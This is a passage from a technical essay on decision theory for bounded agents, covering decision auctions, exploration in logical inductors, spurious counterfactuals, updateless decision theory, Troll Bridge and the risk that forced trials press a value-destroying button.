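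Suppose an option's rewards are random and independent, and an efficient program can compute their means. With probability 1, the agent eventually earns at least the average of those means. For example, if an option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, a program that promises 0.69 gains 0.01 per test on average. A run of losses may bankrupt the program for a time, but the allowances let it try again, and its record eventually rises for good.

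A similar theorem covers rewards that are fixed but too hard to compute. In the paper's example, the agent can bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0, or take a sure 0.6. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which it can't do. An agent that faces a long series of such choices learns to value the digits at 0.5 and take the 0.6. The theorem requires that no method within the agent's own computing limits can pick out a set of digits with a different average. The digits must be too hard for the agent as well as for the programs, because the agent decides when to test the programs. If it could predict the digits, it might use only the 0s to test the program that favours betting on them.

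The agent needs slightly more computing time than the programs it covers. Otherwise one of those programs could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. That promise would exceed the agent's estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, and the agent would never test it. The extra time can be very small. For programs that run in quadratic time, the whole auction takes quadratic time multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. The auction only has to find the highest bid, while a logical inductor has to search for prices that balance all the traders' orders.

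The auction also works without a coin, which matters to Oesterheld and colleagues because they want a theory that doesn't require the agent to be unpredictable. They object in particular to *regret minimisation*, the standard aim in the literature on repeated choices, which compares the agent's reward with what other options would have brought. Suppose the environment predicts that the agent will take option A with probability p. A then brings 1/4 + p/2, and option B brings p/4 more than A. Always taking A brings 0.75, but with a regret of 0.25, because B would have brought 1. Always taking B brings only 0.25, with no regret. A regret minimiser therefore learns to take B and earns a third as much. In the auction, a program can promise 0.75 for A and deliver it, but no program can do the same for B.

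### Games between such agents

When two of these agents play a game against each other, each can secure its *maximin* value, the most that a single fixed action guarantees whatever the opponent does. The theorem on sure rewards implies that each agent comes to earn at least this much on average. The paper's folk theorem is that, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there are two bounded rational inductive agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

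In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The maximin value is 0.2, so the theorem allows lasting cooperation. Two agents can sustain it if they always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds. In the other 2 per cent, they take turns testing programs while the opponent defects. A program that recommends defection and promises more than 0.5 gets only 0.2 in its tests, so its record falls without limit. The agents average at least 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59, so their estimate of 0.5 is not too high.

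The usual folk theorems for repeated games rely on players who fear later punishment, but these agents consider only the current round. The opponent's defection matters because it spoils the tests, which also makes the construction somewhat artificial. A program that recommends cooperation and promises 0.6 fails its tests, although its promise would have held in 98 per cent of the rounds, because the criterion lets the agents choose which rounds count as tests and they choose only the bad ones.

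The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee that an auction will produce it. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, since whatever wins in one auction also wins in the other. If programs can defect in ways that are uncorrelated between the two auctions, for example by using separate sources of noise, cooperation breaks down, and a different version of the paper derives Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own action. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though the programs in them were simple and did not try to coordinate.

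### A choice without the beliefs behind it

A logical inductor prices every sentence, whereas an auction produces only one choice and one estimate per round. Making each decision a choice of the price to pay for a bet would yield probabilities, but worse ones than a logical inductor's. For a fair coin, the agent would give the right price in nearly all rounds, but it would also give every other price infinitely often, because it has to keep testing the programs that recommend them. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could make the agent's estimates fit together as a logical inductor's prices do. They also conjecture that their kind of agent could be built from a logical inductor with randomised actions, which would connect the auction more closely to exploration.

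The auction also covers fewer questions than a logical inductor, which gives sensible prices even to sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that decision problems of this type must give their reward at a definite point, so the reward can depend only on questions that a finite computation answers.

Auctions may be more useful than prices for another kind of agent, one that plans for many situations at once and lets an early opinion overrule later ones wherever the early opinion assigns the choice great importance. If early opinions could assign great importance to every situation, the agent might permanently lock in terrible decisions. Market prices are a poor safeguard because they depend on the balance of orders and hardly at all on the size of those orders. Two traders who value a sentence at 80 and 30 cents settle on the same price whether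 they trade dollars or thousandths of a cent, so a mischievous trader can distort many neglected prices for almost nothing. In an auction, that trader would have to put down real money for each claim and wait until the next day for any refund. With 100 units, it could back at most 200 claims at 0.5 each in one day. Its money would therefore limit its total influence, although the details of such an auction are an unsolved problem.

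### Plans that pay off later

The theory judges each decision by the reward of that round, so it doesn't cover plans whose reward comes much later. If the agent's life divides into short episodes, it can auction a whole plan for each episode. For a life without such breaks, Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that programs could bid on all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, and that the winner of each auction would receive its payments as the rewards arrived. He hadn't analysed this in detail, and he pointed out a difficulty. A program with an excellent plan of 100 steps may lose the auction at step 50 to a foolish program that has plenty of money to waste. The first program therefore has to bid less at the start, and may then never get to carry out its plan.

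Older market designs in AI handle delayed rewards through resale. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* traces these designs from Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid to post messages, to Baum's "Hayek machine". It also describes a general version called the *deep market*. At each step, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner instead of to the auctioneer. A program that does useful preparatory work but earns no reward can therefore sell its position to a program that will earn one. At equilibrium, each bid equals the value of all the rewards still to come.

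Resale can also let a worse action win the auction. Suppose a program takes an action that later earns 0.9 if a fair coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails, so the action is worth 0.6 on average. If the coin lands heads, a rival bids just over 0.6 and takes over. If it lands tails, the rival doesn't bid. The first program therefore collects about 0.6 or 0.3, an average of 0.45, so at the start it can't afford to outbid a program whose action is worth only 0.5. It can defend itself by raising its own bid to 0.9 after heads, but then it has to value every possible outcome instead of only the average.

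The deep market also partly protects blockers again. A program that already holds the right to act can bid its entire fortune at every step, because it pays the bid to itself. In the 2023 auction, blocking is expensive because the money leaves the market. With 100 units in the deep market, a blocker can keep out every poorer rival while it collects 0.5 a step from a bad strategy. To counter this, *Market-based Architectures* proposes a small rent, which takes a fixed fraction of the holder's money at each step. With a rent of 1 per cent, this blocker's fortune would shrink towards about 50 units, where the rent equals its income, and a rival would still need more than that to displace it.

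### Bad programs that come back

Because the allowances never stop, bad programs keep getting tested. A logical inductor can test a new trader with so little money that it barely moves the price. An auction has to follow a program's recommendation completely or not at all, and Oesterheld accepts that a disastrous program will sometimes get its way. The accounts limit the damage to some extent. Once the honest program can always bid 0.9, any other program has to bid at least that much to win, so the total shortfall in reward below 0.9 is at most the money the other programs have to lose. If they have only their allowances, this is about 24 units over a million rounds in the paper's example. But the limit covers only the rewards in those rounds, not harm that lasts beyond them.

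The agent could avoid these tests if it could judge a program by its advice alone. Predictions can be judged this way, because anyone can ignore a prediction and still check it later. But in Oesterheld's example, someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether it was right.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) asks whether an observer in this position can tell which of two parties is better informed. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options, and an adviser recommends options that may never be tried. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more. The observer sees the choices, the recommendations and the rewards of the chosen options, scores each round, and uses the average score to pick the better-informed party. If both simply choose what they think best, the observer can't tell from the record whether following the adviser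 would have brought higher rewards. Babichenko therefore has the two compete, each caring only about being picked. Some scoring rule identifies the better-informed party if they choose at the same time, but no scoring rule works in general if one sees the other's choice first.

With two options, there is also no scoring rule that can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the reward of the best decisions, and choosing at random already guarantees half. A decision-maker who wants to look well informed has reason to choose badly. The programs in a decision auction have no such motive because each follows a fixed rule. They must also state a reward in advance and pay for it if they win.

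## Judging strategies without trying them

An agent that explores or holds auctions learns what a strategy yields only by following it. The third answer to Garrabrant's example is to work out what the strategy would yield and act on the result. In the 5-and-10 game, anyone who knows the rules can tell what 10 pays without taking it, but it is hard to make the market's price for 10 depend on such reasoning no matter which trader has the most money.

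### Prices that respect every proof so far

Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that an inductor which fully trusts proofs would price 10 correctly. This requires the inductor's prices to obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on every day, and the inductor to give probability 1 to everything already proved. The 2016 algorithm prices each sentence separately and meets neither condition exactly. Consistency in the limit is a much weaker condition. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it would allow a reasoner to be certain both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until the reasoner can run the program. Logical inductors do better, but their prices are only approximately consistent on any given day, which isn't enough for an agent that divides by a price close to zero.

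To meet both conditions, the market can divide a total probability of 1 among the open worlds and price each sentence at the combined probability of the worlds in which it is true. Every order then has a probability-weighted average gain of zero across these worlds. The prices must also prevent the day's order from making a profit in any open world. They do this if all the probability falls on the worlds in which the order does best, because its best result then equals its average, which is zero. A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist if the order varies continuously with the prices, and the earlier argument about budgets still applies.

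In the 5-and-10 game, "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" has a short proof, so it is on the list before the agent decides. After that, no open world has the agent taking 10 and getting anything else. Suppose the agent's chance of taking 10 is 1 per cent. The proof changes what a malicious trader can do:

| Case | Probability the trader can impose without the proof | Probability with the proof |
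|---|---|---|
| Takes 5, utility 0.5 | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Takes 10, utility 1 | 0.02 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Takes 10, utility 0 | 0.98 per cent | 0 |
| Utility 1, given that the agent takes 10 | 2 per cent | 100 per cent |

The trader can still make it look unlikely that the agent will take 10, but it can no longer make 10 look bad.

Proofs can also come too early. If, before the agent chose, the list already showed that it takes 5, no open world would have it taking 10, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Logic would also allow a proof of "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 0", because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. Garrabrant regards these *spurious counterfactuals* as another form of the same problem. Agents that decide by proofs can avoid them with the *chicken rule*, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. As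 long as its proofs are sound, the agent then never finds a proof that it won't take some action.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it, recalled that agents with a provability oracle don't need this rule. Such an agent can start with the highest possible utility and take the first action that provably achieves it. He concluded that the fault lies in the approximation, not the ideal it approximates. Eisenstat thought that learning payoffs from experience was a different kind of problem that would require new ideas.

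For example, suppose that taking 10 pays through a machine whose workings the agent doesn't know. The list then contains the results of taking 5 but nothing about 10, so 10 could still have any possible utility. Consistency requires only that the probabilities of these utilities add up to the probability of taking 10. The malicious trader can therefore impose the values in the table's middle column again, and no proof will ever contradict them.

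### Measuring what follows from a false assumption

*Counterfactual Induction* starts from the observation that traders can easily distort a conditional price once "takes 10" is nearly worthless. It adds that people don't seem to reason by dividing small probabilities. When asked how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shock and consider what follows. *Counterfactual Induction* therefore gives each assumption its own set of values, based on the lengths of proofs.

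Let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof that assumption A leads to a contradiction. The post's first candidate for the value of φ in the imaginary world where A holds is

L(A and φ) / L(A)

Suppose the agent will take 5, but proving this means following its whole calculation, which takes a million characters. The assumption "the agent takes 10" then leads to a contradiction only after a million characters. If we add "its utility is 0", a contradiction with the rules of the game follows in, say, 200 characters, so this utility gets a value of 200/1,000,000 = 0.0002. Adding "its utility is 1" doesn't shorten the proof, so that utility gets a value of 1. The agent learns that taking 10 would have been better, even though it takes 5.

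This candidate fails for statements unrelated to the assumption. Neither "it will rain" nor "it will not rain" helps to refute "the agent takes 10", so both would get a value of 1. The post therefore treats the ratio as an upper limit and adds other requirements, including that the values of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

The resulting values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has a value of a half. In a market whose prices are probabilities, the four groups of three together cost 3 dollars, because each event belongs to three groups. A trader that sells one share in each group takes in 3 dollars and owes 2. The market can avoid this loss only if its prices are not ordinary probabilities, so the post uses a looser kind of price. Its author suspected that values meeting all the requirements always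 exist, but could not show this for the requirement that the value of "φ or ψ" never exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The payments in this scheme depend on proofs that anyone can look for, whatever the agent does. A malicious trader that undervalued 10 in the original game would therefore lose money even if the agent never tried taking it. But with the unknown machine, neither a utility of 0 nor a utility of 1 leads to a quick contradiction, so the upper limit is 1 for both options and the proofs don't favour either.

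### Training traders on the actions the agent took

Learning from experience requires another source of evidence. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes to give the traders a possible action as an input. Before round n, the agent goes through its actions one by one. For each action a, it asks every trader what it would bet if the agent took a, and the market sets prices for these orders. The agent ends up with a separate set of beliefs for each action. Benson-Tilsen defines the expected utility of a as

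the sum, over all strings σ of n bits, of Pₙ[a](σ) × U(σ)

Each string describes one way the world might be, as a row of answers to n yes-or-no questions. Pₙ[a] is the probability that the beliefs for a assign to that string. The agent takes the action with the highest sum.

This avoids dividing by a small price, since the beliefs about 10 no longer depend on how likely the agent is to take it. Combined with exploration, the scheme would also simplify the opposing trader's bet, which needed a correction for very low prices of "takes 10". The trader could instead buy the utility whenever its input was 10, and its order would count in full whenever there was a trial.

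The training data, however, come only from actions that the agent took. The market calculates how much money a trader has left by replaying the trader's past orders with the agent's actual past actions as inputs. Orders for other actions don't affect the trader's balance. Benson-Tilsen therefore claims only that the beliefs about the actions taken satisfy the logical induction criterion. A malicious trader can forecast 0.5 when its input is 5 and zero when its input is 10, and its record will be perfect if the agent always takes 5. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

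The agent may still do better when actions resemble one another. Suppose it has tried the numbers 1 to 9, each of which paid a tenth of its value in dollars, and is now offered 10 for the first time. A trader that always forecasts a tenth of the number has made money on the first nine actions and can bet that money on 10. But a second trader, which uses the same rule except that it forecasts zero for 10, has made just as much. If each orders shares in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price, the outcome depends on their places in the list of traders, because each place down halves a trader's weight. If the second trader is ten places below the first, it has 1/1,024 of the first's weight, the price of 10 is about 99.9 cents, and the agent takes 10. If it is one place above, it has twice the first's weight, the price is about 33 cents, and the agent keeps taking 9.

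A list that puts short programs first would tend to favour the rule without the exception. People usually generalise this way, and it seems reasonable here too. But the criterion doesn't require such a list, and some actions really are exceptions.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raises a different objection, which applies to any agent that keeps its beliefs about what an action would bring separate from its ordinary conditional probabilities. If the two disagree, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent. Suppose the agent's conditional expectation of utility given 10 is 30 cents, but its separate belief for 10 is 80 cents. Before the decision, the bookmaker buys a contract on 10 from the agent for 30 cents. When the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to sell the contract back for 80 cents if the agent takes 10. The agent considers this fair by its separate belief, so it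 loses 50 cents whenever it takes 10 and never makes the money back. The paper, a self-described brain-dump, concludes that the two expectations should be equal. However, if the agent never takes 10, the contract is void and the bookmaker earns nothing, so the argument does not apply to a strategy that a malicious trader keeps untried.

### Comparing whole strategies by their averages

One can also assume the problem of untried actions is solved and ask what an agent could do then. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a set of axioms that correctly gives the utility the agent would have had under another strategy. If those axioms imply that 10 would have been worse, that conclusion is correct by assumption.

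The agent, which the post calls *average DT*, has a finite list of strategies and a margin ε. In each round it computes the average utility that each strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far. It keeps its current strategy until another is ahead by more than ε, then switches to the best. With ε = 0.1, an agent that started with "always take 5" would compute an average of 0.5 for that strategy and 1 for "always take 10", and would switch to "always take 10" without having tried it.

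The post proves that the agent's average ends up at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list, provided that each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually become negligible. Once every average has nearly stopped moving, none can overtake the current strategy by more than the margin, so the agent stops switching. If the averages take too long to compute, a logical inductor can estimate them, and the same result holds in the limit. This works because a bet on what a strategy would have earned is a bet on a theorem of the trusted axioms, so it settles whether or not the agent follows the strategy.

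Averages also help with a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor named Omega looks up a digit of pi that the agent has not computed. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it is odd, Omega gives 10,000 dollars to any agent that would have paid in the even case. Once the agent sees that the digit is even, it gains nothing by paying. Over many digits, though, always paying earns an average of 4,950 dollars a round, while refusing earns nothing.

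The answer depends on which rounds belong to the series. If the series contains only the even digits, paying loses 100 dollars every time, even though the agent faces the same request. The post acknowledges this and compares choosing a series to choosing prior beliefs. It also concedes that if a single early decision has permanent effects, the agent ignores them when it chooses.

### Asking an earlier self

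The agent can also get the mugging right by deciding according to its earlier beliefs. Before it computed the digit, it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. *Updateless decision theory* generalises this by having the agent follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Such a plan covers every situation, so the agent needs an opinion on what each action would lead to in each of them, including those it will never face.

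Writing out the plan in advance is infeasible. The opening post of *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) explains that the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, ten steps give 1,023 situations in which to act, and 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor therefore wants the early beliefs to take the form of a program that the later agent can consult one question at a time. When asked, the program would compute what the early agent would have thought.

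The program may run for only about as long as it takes to read the question. Reading the 13-digit position of the trillionth digit of pi takes far less time than computing the digit, so the early belief stays at even odds and the agent pays Omega. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early agent can see the answer at once and keeps its money.

An ordinary logical inductor can't answer such questions separately. Its traders may look at the price of any sentence before they bet on another, so the inductor has to compute all the prices together. Budgets also tie the questions together, because whether a trader can afford a bet depends on what it has spent on every other question, and there are infinitely many.

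Diffractor's solution uses the picture of Hilbert's Hotel, a building with infinitely many floors. All sentences of n symbols have rooms on floor n, so each floor has finitely many. Every day a trader collects money from a bank on the ground floor and climbs. On each floor it can bet on the sentences there, leave some money to pick up the next day, and carry the rest up. It may look at the prices on its own floor and the floors below, for that day and earlier days, but never at prices higher up. A trader with 8 dollars might spend its first day like this:

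| Floor | Money on arrival (dollars) | Spent on bets | Left for tomorrow | Carried up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On day 2, the trader's budget on floor 2 is whatever it carries up from floor 1, plus the dollar it left there. Checking this budget requires no information about the floors above. When a sentence is proved, the bank pays the trader's winnings on the ground floor the next day.

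A price now depends on finitely many others. To price a sentence of 20 symbols on day 30, the market must balance the orders on at most 20 floors for each of 30 days, or at most 600 calculations. Each may be enormous, since an alphabet of ten symbols allows 10²⁰ strings on floor 20. The construction makes the early beliefs computable, but a real agent could not use it as it stands. Diffractor also gives a general version that works for any grouping of sentences in which each group is finite and depends on finitely many others.

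### What the hotel gives up

Diffractor concedes that the ban on looking upwards weakens the traders. Suppose a short sentence puts the agent's expected utility at 0.4, while a longer one implies that tomorrow's estimate will be 0.6. In an ordinary market, a trader would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices met. In the hotel, a bet on the short sentence can't depend on the price of the longer one, so only the longer sentence's price can adjust. Merging the lowest floors allows some of these bets, but the merging has to stop somewhere. Diffractor had an argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow a certain updateless rule, but it relied on a forbidden bet, and he has not found a replacement.

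Traders can also lose money by carrying it upwards forever. The bank can check only finitely many floors, so it counts any money above those as lost. To be safe, a trader has to leave some money behind as it climbs, so it has almost nothing to bet with on the high floors. If the trader in the table keeps carrying up half its money, it reaches floor 20 with about 0.0015 cents. A rival that carries one cent straight to floor 20 arrives with about 655 times as much, and can set bad prices there and on the floors above.

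A trader could instead carry its money very high and get it back by buying a long sentence that is certainly true, which pays out when the bank finds the proof. But the trader can't bet while it waits. If it climbs as high as the Ackermann function allows, it trades on day 2, then day 7, then a day whose number is far too long to write out. So prices can't be good both for very distant questions and on a typical day. Diffractor, who is going by memory and gives no proof, is fairly sure that some version of the hotel gives sensible prices, in the limit, to all sentences of up to c × n symbols on day n, for any fixed c. He thinks the range might extend to any polynomial in n.

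The opening post of *UDT1.01* says that the larger attempt to turn updateless decision theory into an algorithm "didn't quite succeed". The index lists five of the ten planned posts, and the algorithm was to appear in the eighth.

The hotel makes it possible to get the early market's estimate for any untried strategy, but gives no reason to trust that estimate. A bet on what 10 would bring still settles only through a proof or a trial. If the unknown machine pays for 10 and the agent never takes 10, a malicious trader on a low floor is as safe as it was in Garrabrant's market. For very distant situations, Diffractor suggests that the agent ignore its earliest beliefs and consult a later version of itself. That version will have seen more results, but none from an action the agent has never taken.

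## What random trials can get wrong or destroy

A malicious trader can no longer control the price once the agent has tried the neglected action often enough. The case for exploration therefore assumes that a trial shows what the agent would get by choosing the action deliberately, and that the agent can carry on afterwards. Either assumption can be false, in which case more trials don't fix the problem.

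### A reward for being predictable

Garrabrant also describes a version of the 5-and-10 game in which the agent earns more when the market expects it to take 5. The utility in each round is

(action + 100 × P) / 1000

where the action is 5 or 10, and P is the market's price for "the agent takes 5" just before the choice. If the agent takes 5 in every round, P approaches 1 and the agent earns 105/1000 = 0.105 a round. If it takes 10 in every round, P approaches 0 and it earns only 0.010.

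Random trials lead the agent to the worse habit. The market sets its price before the coin lands and can't foresee the coin, so a trial changes the action but not P:

| Price of "the agent takes 5" | Utility from taking 5 | Utility from taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Whatever the price of "the agent takes 5", taking 10 brings 0.005 more utility than taking 5. An agent that starts out taking 5 therefore gets better results from its rare trials of 10, and it switches. The price of "the agent takes 5" then falls, which removes most of the utility from both actions, but trials of 5 still do worse than 10. The agent settles on 10 and gets about a tenth of the utility it had before. This happens without a malicious trader, and the market's conditional expectations are accurate throughout.

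Over many rounds, the agent's habit determines the price, and random trials never compare one habit with the other. For a single round at a given price, the trials do measure exactly what matters, because the price no longer depends on the agent when it acts. Some philosophers similarly defend taking both boxes in *Newcomb's problem*, where a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave a second box with a small prize. Taking both boxes always adds the small prize, but players who do so usually find the closed box empty.

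If the predictor could foresee the trials, P would be 1 whenever the agent took 5 and 0 whenever it took 10. A trial of 5 would then earn 0.105 and a trial of 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would instead learn to take 5. But the agent's own market must be unable to predict the trials, since otherwise its price for the action not taken could fall to zero and leave the conditional expectation undefined.

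The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. As in the earlier dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The opponent cooperates with the same probability that it expects the agent to cooperate. While that probability is 99 per cent, cooperating earns the agent 0.594 on average and a surprise defection earns 0.992, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this. Once it cooperates only 1 per cent of the time, defecting earns the agent 0.208 on average, but surprise cooperation earns only 0.006.

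Bell, Linsefors and colleagues find a similar limit outside logical induction, for value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and use the estimates to choose. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* strategy, meaning one where every action the learner chooses is the best one given that it follows that strategy. Always taking 5 isn't ratifiable in Garrabrant's game, because taking 10 gives a higher reward once the market predicts 5.

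A decision auction does no better if its programs can see P before they bid. A program that recommends 10 can then promise (10 + 100 × P)/1000 in every round and keep that promise, while the highest honest promise from a program that recommends 5 is 0.005 lower. However, the auction learns to take 5 if the predictor can work out the auction's result in advance, because every choice of 5 then brings 0.105.

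### Two decision theories, the same trials

The agent may seem to have the wrong theory of choice. An agent using *evidential* decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent takes it. An agent using *causal* decision theory judges an action by what the action would cause. Evidential agents are usually said to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and causal agents to take both.

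Evidential and causal agents can both use a logical inductor. The evidential agent looks up the expected utility given an action. The causal agent looks it up given that it takes the action in a trial, which is meant to remove any correlation between its reasons and the result. The two agents mostly behave alike. In a choice between 5 and 10, an agent that has settled on 10 takes 5 only in trials, so both agents learn about 5 from the same rounds. In Newcomb's problem, both take two boxes if the predictor has no more information than their own market, and one box if the predictor knows the action for certain.

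The two theories provably agree in the simplest games, where the utility depends only on the action and no two actions bring the same utility. For a wider class of games, their agreement is only a conjecture, and it also requires that the environment treat a trial the same as a deliberate choice. Where the theories agree, switching from one to the other won't help an agent whose trials mislead it.

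### Trying out whole strategies

*Predictable Exploration*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, proposes trials that others can foresee. In the simplest version, a trial of 5 would be announced in advance to give the price time to adjust. This would work in Garrabrant's game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent that expects cooperation can defect, and the agent would learn that predictable cooperation doesn't benefit it.

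Demski therefore suggests trying whole strategies instead of single actions. His example is *NicerBot*, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose it adds 5 percentage points. With the payoffs above, an opponent that always defects gets an average of 0.24, and one that cooperates 95 per cent of the time gets 0.62. So an opponent that can foresee a trial of NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that being NicerBot is worthwhile.

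Not every opponent would respond this way. Agents that learn from surprise trials will defect, because their trials don't change NicerBot's estimate and so make defection look better. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect until the agent adopts a strategy that cooperates much more often than the opponent does. It would accept a worse result in the current round to teach the agent which strategies to use.

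The agent also has to hide the trials from its own market while revealing them to everyone else. Demski's solution is to let an earlier state of the market choose the strategy. In round 1,000,000, for example, the market as it stood on day 1,000 might choose a strategy, which then uses the latest prices to pick an action. The early market can't predict its own trials, so its conditional expectations remain usable. The later market, and any opponent with as much computing time, can compute what the early market chose. In Garrabrant's game, a trial of "always take 5" would then earn about 0.105.

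A follow-up post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, argues that this method also handles a puzzle called *XOR blackmail*. In 1 per cent of rounds, a disaster strikes and the agent loses 2 units. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding 1 unit, but only if either the disaster will strike or the agent will pay, and not both. An agent that tests its responses to the letter finds that it loses 1 unit whenever it pays and 2 whenever it refuses, so it learns to pay.

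But paying only affects which rounds the letter arrives in, and doesn't prevent disasters. An agent that always pays gets the letter in 99 per cent of rounds and loses an average of 1.01 units a round, including losses from disasters. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only before a disaster and loses an average of 0.02 units a round. Foreseeable trials don't help if they begin after the letter has arrived, because they then include only rounds in which it was sent. If the early market chooses a strategy before it knows about any letter, it can compare the two averages and refuse.

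The method's weak point is deciding how early to choose a strategy. If the agent chooses too late, market prices may already reflect the prediction or the letter, but if it chooses too early, they may still be absurd. Choosing early also slows learning. If the strategy for round n came from the market on day log₂(n), the agent would not benefit from 100 days of prices until about round 10³⁰. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no principled rule for the timing and calls the method a "dirty hack".

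Settling whether such trials work would require a proof that a single agent ends up taking 10 in the original game and 5 in the version with the prediction reward, without being told which game it is playing. The proof would also need a rule for choosing the early market that doesn't depend on knowing the game. The follow-up post gives informal arguments for several games, but no such rule.

### The troll under the bridge

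Some environments respond to the agent's reasons for acting. In *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason". In the version for logical inductors, the dumb reason is exploration. Crossing safely brings 10, staying put brings 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes brings −10. The agent could get 10 by deliberately choosing to cross, yet there is an argument that it never will:

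1. Suppose the market has a proof that crossing brings −10.
2. If the market respects proofs, its expected utility given crossing is then −10, so the agent prefers to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, so crossing brings −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The system therefore proves that crossing brings −10. From then on the agent crosses only in trials, and every trial ends in an explosion.

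The agent's refusal to cross the bridge would be less puzzling if it came only from low initial expectations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an ordinary learner with high initial expectations would cross, get 10 and keep crossing. But the argument from Löb's theorem stops the agent whatever it expected at first. The agent is like a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves, but concludes that it would lose because only bad players risk their queen and a bad player would bungle the mate.

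This is a problem for Eisenstat's answer to the original game, because step 2 depends on prices keeping up with proofs, which is also what protected the market in that game. Letting prices lag behind proofs would block the argument, but traders could then profit from the lag, and it would be odd to leave a known error in the market only to get the right answer in one puzzle.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a different kind of conditional contract. It would still be void if the agent didn't cross, but its price wouldn't follow automatically from the prices of ordinary sentences, so a proof that crossing was bad wouldn't force the price down. If crossing always went well in practice, traders could keep the price high by betting on their experience. The post doesn't construct such contracts, and according to the post, an agent using them would probably still need forced trials.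 The agent would also lose the protection that proofs provided against the malicious trader.

The argument may not apply to real logical inductors. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* presents it as a sketch whose details the author hasn't checked. By any given day an inductor has found only finitely many proofs, whereas Löb's theorem concerns a system with no time limit. A complete proof that accounted for the inductor's time limit would establish the argument against ordinary conditional prices. A working version of the new contract, with a proof that an agent using it crosses, would show that the problem comes from how the market calculates those prices.

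### An action that ends everything

The second assumption, that the agent can carry on after a trial, fails if one of its actions is a button that destroys all value forever. Density-zero exploration requires the expected number of trials of each action to grow without limit. If the agent presses the button in round n with probability pₙ, decided by independent coin tosses, its chance of not having pressed it by round N is

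(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N) ≤ e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The sum in the exponent is the expected number of presses. Since it grows without limit, the chance of survival approaches zero. If the probability of a press in round n is 1/(n + 1), the chance of survival after N rounds is exactly 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million after a million rounds.

A slower schedule delays learning as much as it delays the disaster. Suppose the agent tries all its neglected actions equally often. By the time it expects to have tried 10 four times, which is enough to defeat the trader with 98 dollars, the chance that it has never pressed the button is at most 1.8 per cent.

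The agent could avoid this by leaving the button out of its trials, but it would have to know which action was the button, and it can't learn that from market prices. A trader that correctly bets against the button and a trader that wrongly bets against 10 both sell contracts on an untried action, and both get their stakes back as long as the agent doesn't take that action. Exploration is meant to expose the second trader by trying the action, but it tests the first trader's bet in the same way. A proof of what the button does would be enough to identify it, if the agent had the proof before pressing the button.

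Auctions have the same problem. Suppose one program bids 0.9 for a safe option that yields 0.9, and another recommends the button and promises 1. Because its allowances add up to infinity, the second program can eventually have enough to win. The agent then presses the button and every later reward is zero, yet the auction still meets the theory's two conditions, since no program can promise more than zero and deliver. The theorem about safe options doesn't prevent this, because it counts only the options open in each round, and after the button is pressed they are all worthless. The agent is safe from this program only if its own estimate is already 1, the highest possible reward, which no promise can exceed.

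### Learning everything means trying everything

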